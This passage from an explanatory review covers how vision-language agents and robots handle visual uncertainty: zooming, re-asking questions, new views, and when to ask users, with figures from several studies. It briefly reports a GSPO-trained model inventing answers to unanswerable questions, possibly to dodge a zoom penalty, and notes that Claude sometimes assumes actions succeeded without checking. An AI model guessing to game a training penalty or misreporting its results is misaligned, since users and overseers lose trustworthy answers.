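| Plus GSPO | 20% | 83% | 67% | 57% | 59% |

Training on examples improved every column. On another test, ZoomBench, it also reduced from 27% to 11% the share of final zooms that repeated an earlier region or added nothing. GSPO cut unnecessary zooms further, but the resulting model invented answers to 30 of the 74 unanswerable questions, twice as many as before. Wei and colleagues suggest this happened because the GSPO training contained no unanswerable questions. The penalty for zooming may also have contributed, because a model can avoid it by guessing immediately.

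To measure recovery, Wei and colleagues gave every version the same bad first crop on each of 150 questions. The version trained on examples then found the evidence in 89% of cases but answered correctly in 56%, so it often found the right region without reading it correctly. In one case, all four versions found an umbrella but got its colour wrong.

### When a zoom tool makes things worse

A zoom tool can lower a model's accuracy if the model gets no additional training. Wei and colleagues compared the original Qwen3-VL-4B answering directly with the same model using its standard cropping tool. With the tool, accuracy rose from 41% to 53% on ZoomBench, but fell from 81% to 72% on V\*Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, and from 69% to 57% on ActiView. Developers should therefore test whether such a tool helps their model on their task.

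Training a model to notice fine detail in a single pass can also replace some of the zooming. ZwZ-4B, which was trained this way and is the same size as ZoomLynx, scored 92.7% on V\*Bench, close to the 93.7% that ZoomLynx scored after training on examples. Most of the evidence for those questions must already have been in the image that ZwZ-4B received. The gap was wider on ZoomBench, where ZwZ-4B scored 55.7% and ZoomLynx scored 61.0%. ZoomLynx also slightly outscored GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on both tests, but those two models answered without zooming, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better with the same tool.

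### Zoom in current computer-use tools

Anthropic and OpenAI handle second looks differently. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, zooming is one of 17 actions available to Claude and is on by default. The model names a region, and the developer's program captures that part of the display again at full resolution, recovering detail lost when the screenshot was shrunk. On the 4K shopping page, each basket icon is about 15 pixels across in Claude's normal screenshot, but a zoom would show it at its original 23 pixels or larger.

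After zooming, Claude still has to give its click in the coordinates of the full screenshot. UI-Zoomer's program calculates those coordinates, but Claude has to match the enlarged view to the full one itself. Zooming may therefore help Claude tell the baskets apart more than it helps Claude click accurately.

Claude decides when to zoom. If it zooms too rarely, Anthropic advises developers to ask about a specific region instead of the whole screen. Anthropic's advice on missed clicks follows the same principle as the research. It recommends zooming when targets are very small or detail is lost, but a more specific instruction or smaller steps when Claude clicks the wrong one of several similar elements.

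OpenAI's computer tool has actions for taking a screenshot and waiting, but not for zooming. OpenAI recommends sending screenshots at their original level of detail, so that less detail is lost in the first look. For GPT-6 Astra, it instead recommends having the model write code that operates the computer and displays screenshots. That code could also crop and enlarge any part of a screenshot before displaying it.

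Taking more screenshots can eventually lower the resolution of each one. Anthropic applies a stricter size limit to every image in a request that contains more than 20, so a developer who keeps a long history has to limit screenshots to 2,000 pixels a side, down from 2,576, or delete old ones. Anthropic also estimates that each screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens.

### Asking more about the same picture

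When an agent can't get a better image, it can ask more questions about the one it has. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called ReCoVERR, which the system uses when a VLM's confidence in its answer is below the threshold. Instead of abstaining at once, the system has a language model write related questions about the image. The VLM answers them, and the system keeps only the high-confidence answers. If these support the original answer strongly enough, the system gives the original answer.

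Suppose a VLM answers that a photograph shows a restaurant kitchen, but with low confidence. It may still identify several stoves, a row of hanging pans and people in white jackets with high confidence. Together these details make the answer much more likely, and finding them doesn't require a new photograph. By looking for such evidence, ReCoVERR let three models answer up to 20% more questions on two sets of questions about photographs, without lowering the accuracy of the answers they gave.

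Each new question draws on a part of the image that the first answer may not have used, so this method can help even though rereading the same pixels generally helps little. It is less promising for the two baskets. The model could confirm that the left icon shows a basket, that it is near the "Pay now" button and that shopping sites usually let people save a basket, but these facts either apply to both icons or come from the same expectation that caused the mistake. Only the arrow distinguishes the icons, so the extra answers could raise the system's confidence without making it more likely to be right.

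### Taking a new picture

If a page is still loading, the agent has to wait and take another screenshot. Anthropic's tool lets Claude wait for up to 300 seconds, and its sample code pauses for half a second after each click. OpenAI's sample code waits two seconds when the model's output calls for a pause. A fixed delay may be too short for a slow page and needlessly long for a fast one. A program could instead compare screenshots taken a moment apart and continue when they stop changing, but a simple comparison would fail on a page with an animated advertisement because the screenshots would keep changing.

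Current tools also let an agent act without looking. Claude can send several actions in one reply, such as a click followed by typing, so the later ones depend on a screen it hasn't seen. Anthropic tells developers to stop the sequence if an action fails. But a click that empties the wrong basket has worked technically, so the sequence would continue. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot and assess the result after every step. Because this check comes after the click, it can help Claude recover from opening the wrong menu but can't prevent a mistaken payment.

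A robot has many more views to choose from, so it needs a rule for when it has seen enough. In *Explore until Confident*, Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) developed one for a robot that answers multiple-choice questions about an unfamiliar home. As the robot moves, it builds a map, and a VLM helps it choose which areas to explore next. The VLM also scores the possible answers from each view.

It would be risky for an agent to stop as soon as one answer seems confident, because each new view is another chance to be confidently wrong. Similarly, each extra threshold a developer tests is another chance for a bad one to pass.

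Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole explorations instead of single views. For each labelled practice run, they take the lowest score that the right answer received at any step. They then set a threshold that this lowest score passes in, for example, 90% of the runs. In a new home, the robot keeps the answers whose scores pass the threshold and stops when only one is left. If the new homes resemble the practice ones, the right answer passes the threshold at every step in about 90% of explorations.

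This protection can make the robot slow. If the practice runs contain many uninformative views, such as blank walls, the lowest scores, and therefore the threshold, will be very low. Wrong answers will then stay above the threshold for longer, so the robot will keep exploring. Even so, the method was more efficient in simulated and real homes than versions without calibrated confidence or without the VLM's help in choosing where to go.

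A blind person with a phone can also move the camera, but needs to know which way. "I can't tell" is of little use if the label on a tin is just outside the left edge of the photograph. *Right This Way* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether VLMs could give such directions for photographs taken by blind people. The researchers made training examples by cropping the answer out of images, so the right direction was known. Fine-tuning on these examples clearly improved the models' guidance.

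Directions like these help when a photograph is badly framed, but a dark photograph needs more light and a blurred one needs a steadier hand. The system therefore has to identify why it can't answer, which He and Chen found harder than recognising that it can't. If it identifies the wrong reason, the person may take a second photograph with the same fault.

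## When should the agent ask the user?

A user can often settle a doubt that another look at the screen can't. But each question takes the user's time, and the answer helps only if the user checks before answering. Whether to ask therefore depends on how harmful a mistake would be, whether the agent could undo it, and how carefully the user answers. Agents that work on screens mostly ask about preferences, permissions and risky actions. Some newer robots also ask because the model may have misread the scene.

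### The price of a question

Suppose, as before, that a right click is worth 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A question costs 0.2 points and always leads to the right click, so asking is worth 0.8 points. A click with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p - 9(1-p)$ points on average, which is more than 0.8 only if $p$ is above 98%. With a loss of $c$ for a wrong click and a cost of $q$ for a question, the agent should ask if

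$$1 - p > \frac{q}{1+c}.$$

The denominator is $1+c$ because a wrong click loses $c$ points and also misses the point for a right one.

When the only alternative was to hold back, the agent had to be 90% confident to click. With a user available, it should also ask when its confidence is between 90% and 98%. In the two-baskets example, where its confidence was 55%, clicking would lose 3.5 points on average. The agent should still zoom in first if zooming carries a smaller penalty than asking and has a fair chance of resolving the uncertainty.

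The thresholds change a lot with the circumstances:

| Situation | Hold back | Ask | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user always answers correctly | never | below 98% | above 98% |
| The same, but the agent can undo a wrong click for 0.5 points | never | below 60% | above 60% |
| The user's answers are right 95% of the time | never | below 93% | above 93% |
| The user approves half of the proposed clicks without looking | below 84% | 84% to 96% | above 96% |
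| The user approves 80% of them without looking | below 90% | never | above 90% |

In the second row, the agent notices every mistake, reverses it and then makes the right click. If it noticed only half of its mistakes and lost the usual 9 points on each of the others, it should ask whenever its confidence was below 96%. An undo button is therefore of little use when the agent doesn't notice its mistake, for example when it empties the basket but believes it has saved it.

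If the user's answers were right less than 92% of the time, the agent should never ask, because abstaining would be better than acting on them. The last two rows assume that a user who looks before answering will correct every mistake, while one who doesn't will approve the agent's choice. If the user gives 80% of approvals without looking, a question prevents too few mistakes to be worth asking.

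### Learning when to hand over a step

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) built *OS-Kairos*, a phone agent whose model writes a confidence score with every action and hands the step to a person if the score is too low. To obtain training data, they had OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, an open model for operating screens, attempt 1,000 tasks on real phones under GPT-4o's supervision. At each step, the smaller model proposed an action. GPT-4o, helped by software that reads the text on the screen, proposed its own action, compared the two and scored the smaller model's proposal from 1 to 5. The phone carried out the smaller model's action if it scored 5 and GPT-4o's otherwise, so that the task could continue past the mistake.

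Cheng and colleagues checked and corrected these records, then fine-tuned the smaller model to write each action followed by its score. The finished agent asks for help when it writes a score below 4.

The score predicts whether GPT-4o would approve the action, so it should fall when the agent misreads an icon, but also when it plans badly or lacks information. In one example, the agent scrolled when it should have clicked a filter button. It may have overlooked the button or misunderstood the task, and the label doesn't show which. The tasks also included pop-ups, missing permissions and vague instructions, so many requests for help probably had nothing to do with misreading the screen. And if GPT-4o misread the screen the same way the smaller model did, it would have given the mistake a high score.

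OS-Kairos completed 88% of the test tasks. The original model completed 14%, and a version fine-tuned on the same data but unable to ask for help completed 56%. However, the recorded correct action was used in place of a person's response, so every request for help produced a correct step.

Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the agent asked, but their other figures allow an estimate. The agent's decisions about whether to ask were right 86.9% of the time overall, with rates of 70.8% for intervention and 96.4% for acting alone. If the last two rates are percentages of the steps on which the agent asked and those on which it acted alone, it asked on about 37% of steps, and almost three in ten requests were unnecessary. If they are percentages of the steps that needed help and those that didn't, as the formulas define them, it asked on about 29%. The tasks average about five steps,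 so a person had to handle roughly one and a half to two steps per task. The estimate is rough because the published rates aren't fully consistent. In a comparison with another supervising model, the overall rate is lower than both of the rates it should average.

On 50 tasks on real phones, where the helper could make mistakes, the results were less impressive:

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
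| Original model alone | 26% |
| GPT-4o alone | 36% |
| OS-Kairos, helped by GPT-4o | 32% |
| OS-Kairos, helped by a person | 70% |

With GPT-4o as the helper, the agent that asked for help completed only three more tasks than the original model. Asking at the right moment helps little if the helper often gives a wrong answer.

The main test also can't show whether OS-Kairos asks when it confuses two similar icons. The test counts a click as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen's width of the recorded position. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, that is about 150 pixels, so a click on a neighbouring icon could easily pass.

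### Questions about the situation

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriOS* that an agent like OS-Kairos interrupts the task without explaining what is wrong. Their own agent asks the user a question and then acts on the answer. It asks in four situations, none of which is a misreading by the model: something is wrong with the device (such as a pop-up or a lost connection), the next action is sensitive, the instruction lacks information, or several choices would fit the instruction.

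Training used each labelled screenshot for two exercises. In the first, the model sees the instruction and the screenshot, names the situation and writes the question. In the second, it also sees the question and the user's answer, and produces the action. A 7B model got 57% of steps right when the two exercises for each screenshot were consecutive in training, and 41% when the order was random. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for recognising the situation, asking the right question and acting correctly.

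The table compares the final 32B agent with the strongest other model tested. The screenshot counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Situation | Screenshots | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | VeriOS agent, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several choices fit | 42 | 16.7% | 47.6% |
| Information missing | 14 | 21.4% | 73.2% |
| Something wrong with the device | 22 | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 27 | 77.8% | 94.1% |
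| Normal | 82 | 72.0% | 70.1% |

Wu and colleagues report an overall result of 73.8% for the agent, but these figures average about 70%, compared with 54% for the other model. The other model probably received no user answers in this comparison, in which case it could only guess what the user wanted. The gains in the first two rows would then mostly show the value of having the information the other model lacked.

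Most misreadings of ordinary pages belong in the last row, where the agent is trained to act without asking. The agent failed on about 30% of these screenshots. Some of these failures may have been unnecessary questions, but if the agent misread an icon on an otherwise normal page, its training gave it no reason to ask.

Even after the user answered, the agent chose correctly in fewer than half of the cases where several choices would fit. One likely reason is that it still has to find the chosen option on the screen. In the two-baskets example, a user might reply "the one with the arrow", which doesn't help an agent that can't make out the arrow. "The one on the right" would work, as would letting the user tap the icon.

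*Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* (Hao, Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes RecAgent, a phone agent that separates perceptual uncertainty from decision uncertainty and responds to each differently. But the paper uses "perceptual uncertainty" to mean the difficulty of finding the right element on a crowded screen. RecAgent handles this by shortening the list of elements, keeping those that match the current goal by keyword, by similarity of meaning or in the judgement of a language model. In one example, this cut the list from 47 elements to five. If an action then fails, the agent goes back, removes the element it chose and tries another.

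Together, the filter and the retries raised the share of completed tasks on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, from 40.5% to 47.8%. But the filter can also lower accuracy. On 62 especially crowded screens, the agent chose the right element 65% of the time without a filter, 53% with only the keyword match and 69% with all three matches. The keyword match presumably removed the right element in some cases, which is a particular risk when that element is an icon without a text label. Retrying also can't undo some actions, such as a click on "Pay now".

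RecAgent asks the user only about what Hao and colleagues call decision uncertainty, such as how sweet a coffee should be. A separate module decides after each successful step whether to ask. Hao and colleagues ran all their benchmarks without this module, so they did not measure when it asks or how much the answers help.

### Asking when several plans remain plausible

An earlier robotics paper, *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), introduced KnowNo, a method for asking with a statistical guarantee. The robot asks when more than one plan remains plausible. Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model receives a written description of the scene and writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five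 a probability.

KnowNo narrows down the options with conformal prediction, using the same kind of threshold as *Explore until Confident*. For a target of 85% success, the developers set the threshold so that about 85% of the correct options pass in a collection of labelled scenarios (400 in these experiments). The options that pass in a new scenario form a set.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, and the threshold is 0.2, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If only one option is left, it acts. The set contains the correct option in at least 85% of new scenarios, provided they resemble the labelled ones. If the user always picks the correct option when asked, the robot will therefore have the correct plan at least that often. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks, and *Explore until Confident* later calibrated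 on whole explorations.

In tests in an office kitchen, a robot had a correct plan in 87% of cases and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, needed help in 81% of cases to achieve the same rate. Without help, only 62% of plans were correct. A weaker language model also met the target, but had to ask for help in 86% of cases.

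The guarantee covers the plan but not its execution, and the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the description of the scene is correct, which Ren and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. The description comes from an object detector or, in some tests, from a source that is always right. If the detector called the metal bowl plastic, the language model would choose between plans for the wrong objects, and its probabilities would not reflect the error. KnowNo therefore asks about vague instructions, such as "the bowl" or "a few blocks", and about the user's preferences.

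### When the robot may have misread the scene

Later work drops the assumption that perception is correct, though often without having the agent ask more questions. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) computes separate scores for perception and planning in robots that drive or navigate. The perception score is a calibrated lower bound on the chance that the robot has recognised what it sees. When this score is low, the robot observes the scene again instead of asking a person. Combined with extra training on clear cases, these repeat observations raised task success by up to 5% and reduced the variability of the results by up to 40%.

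*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) similarly uses a planner that determines whether a mismatch between the plan and the scene comes from a misreading that a new view could correct. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives its planner the probability of each reading instead of a yes or no. In one example, a radio is visible behind the robot's gripper, and the model wrongly infers that the robot is holding a book. The planner looks for a plan that would work under every plausible reading, which could make it unnecessary to ask the user or look again.

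A system that asks because of a possible misreading needs an estimate that doesn't depend on the model's own confidence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, take this estimate from the model's past record. They keep a set of labelled examples, each with a picture, a description and an object that does or doesn't match it. For a new request, a program compares the wording, the picture and the fit between the two with those of the stored examples. Each example gets a weight that shrinks with its distance $d$ in all three comparisons:

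$$w = e^{-10\,d_{\text{text}}}\; e^{-10\,d_{\text{cross}}}\; e^{-10\,d_{\text{visual}}}$$

The program then uses the weighted examples to estimate the chance that the chosen object is the right one. Suppose the model picks a bottle of disinfectant when the user wants hairspray. If it has often confused bottles in similar examples, the estimate will be low, even if the model's confidence is high this time. If there are few similar examples, the estimate is uncertain, which is a sign of unfamiliar input.

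On a standard set of photographs with described objects, Zhang and colleagues' method raised Molmo's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, from 69.5 to 80.9. Running the model on five altered copies of each image gave 82.5, and combining both methods gave 88.3. Zhang and colleagues say their method consistently outperforms altered copies while keeping computation under control. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, however, even three copies did slightly better (87.9 against 86.0), so the new method's main advantage is that it needs only one run of the model. It helped little or not at all when the stored examples came from a very different kind of scene, but it didn't make the results worse.

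The robot uses these probabilities to choose whether to ask an open question, confirm one object, grasp it, or move an obstacle. In simulated dialogues, it identified the right object more often than KnowNo's method did with the same number of questions. On a real robot, it did significantly better than GPT-5.1, even when GPT-5.1 received the same perception results. That comparison covered 70 objects in only ten scenes, so it is weaker evidence than 70 independent trials.

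With this estimate, a likely misreading can trigger a question. But the estimate doesn't separate misreadings from vague descriptions, because both raise the model's error rate on similar examples. The robot may therefore ask the user about something it could have settled by moving its camera.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, make that distinction explicit. Their robot arm carries a camera, and a VLM decides whether to look from another angle, ask the user or pick an object. They compared it with three simpler methods in nine tabletop scenes:

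| Method | Scenes resolved | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an object at once | 2 | 0 |
| Asks about one candidate at a time | 7 | 9 |
| Asks the user to choose among visible candidates | 7 | 8 |
| Looks first, then asks if necessary | 9 | 3 |

In five scenes, the robot needed a detail such as a letter on top of a box or small print on a book, and each time it got that detail by looking instead of asking the user. In two others, the user hadn't said which of several medicines to fetch, so the robot had to ask, but a closer look let it name the medicines in its question. In the last two, the requested medicine was outside the first view. The methods that couldn't move the camera failed in both, because asking about the visible boxes couldn't lead them to the right one.

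Each method had only one try per scene, so the exact counts mean little, but the scenes show clearly why the cause of the doubt matters. Looking can also take more steps than asking. The robot took 16 new views to find a book's volume number, when one question would have been enough.

### What the questions demand of the user

In KnowNo, a robot sorting three toy food items with a 75% success target asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes help rates in this kind of planner as potentially prohibitive and fine-tunes the language model so that fewer options remain in the set. This reduces the number of questions while keeping the guarantee. The method still counts every question equally, although inspecting a crowded screen takes more work than naming a favourite drink.

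The wording of a question can make it harder to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) warns that difficult questions lead to wrong or uncertain answers, which then require more questions. Its robot looks for a visible attribute that people can easily name and that would narrow the choice most. If two of four cups are red and two are blue, asking about the colour halves the candidates, provided the robot has identified the colours correctly.

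None of these studies measures how often users approve a proposal without looking. KnowNo assumes that people help faithfully, and the main test of OS-Kairos replaces them with recorded correct actions. In one exchange from Liu and Yang's experiments, the requested medicine was out of view, and the robot, using one of the simpler methods, asked whether the user meant "the black object that is a white medicine box". The user answered yes, and the robot got the wrong box. A single answer can't show how common such mistakes are, or whether the user was careless or confused.

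Users may become more likely to approve proposals without checking them as agents improve. With a threshold of 98%, an agent will ask about a click that has a 95% chance of being right. The user will find that the proposal was correct in 19 of 20 such cases, and may stop checking. The simple rule for asking assumes that the user's attention is fixed, but a strict threshold could make users less attentive and the questions less useful. Researchers could measure this by mixing wrong proposals with a realistic number of right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones users catch as the session goes on.

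A careful user can also approve a misreading if the question repeats it. If the agent mistakes the icon that empties the basket for the one that saves it, the agent may ask, "Shall I save your basket?" The user says yes, and the agent empties the basket. The question should instead show an enlarged crop of the icon from the original screenshot, with the click point marked, so the user can see the cross that the agent missed.
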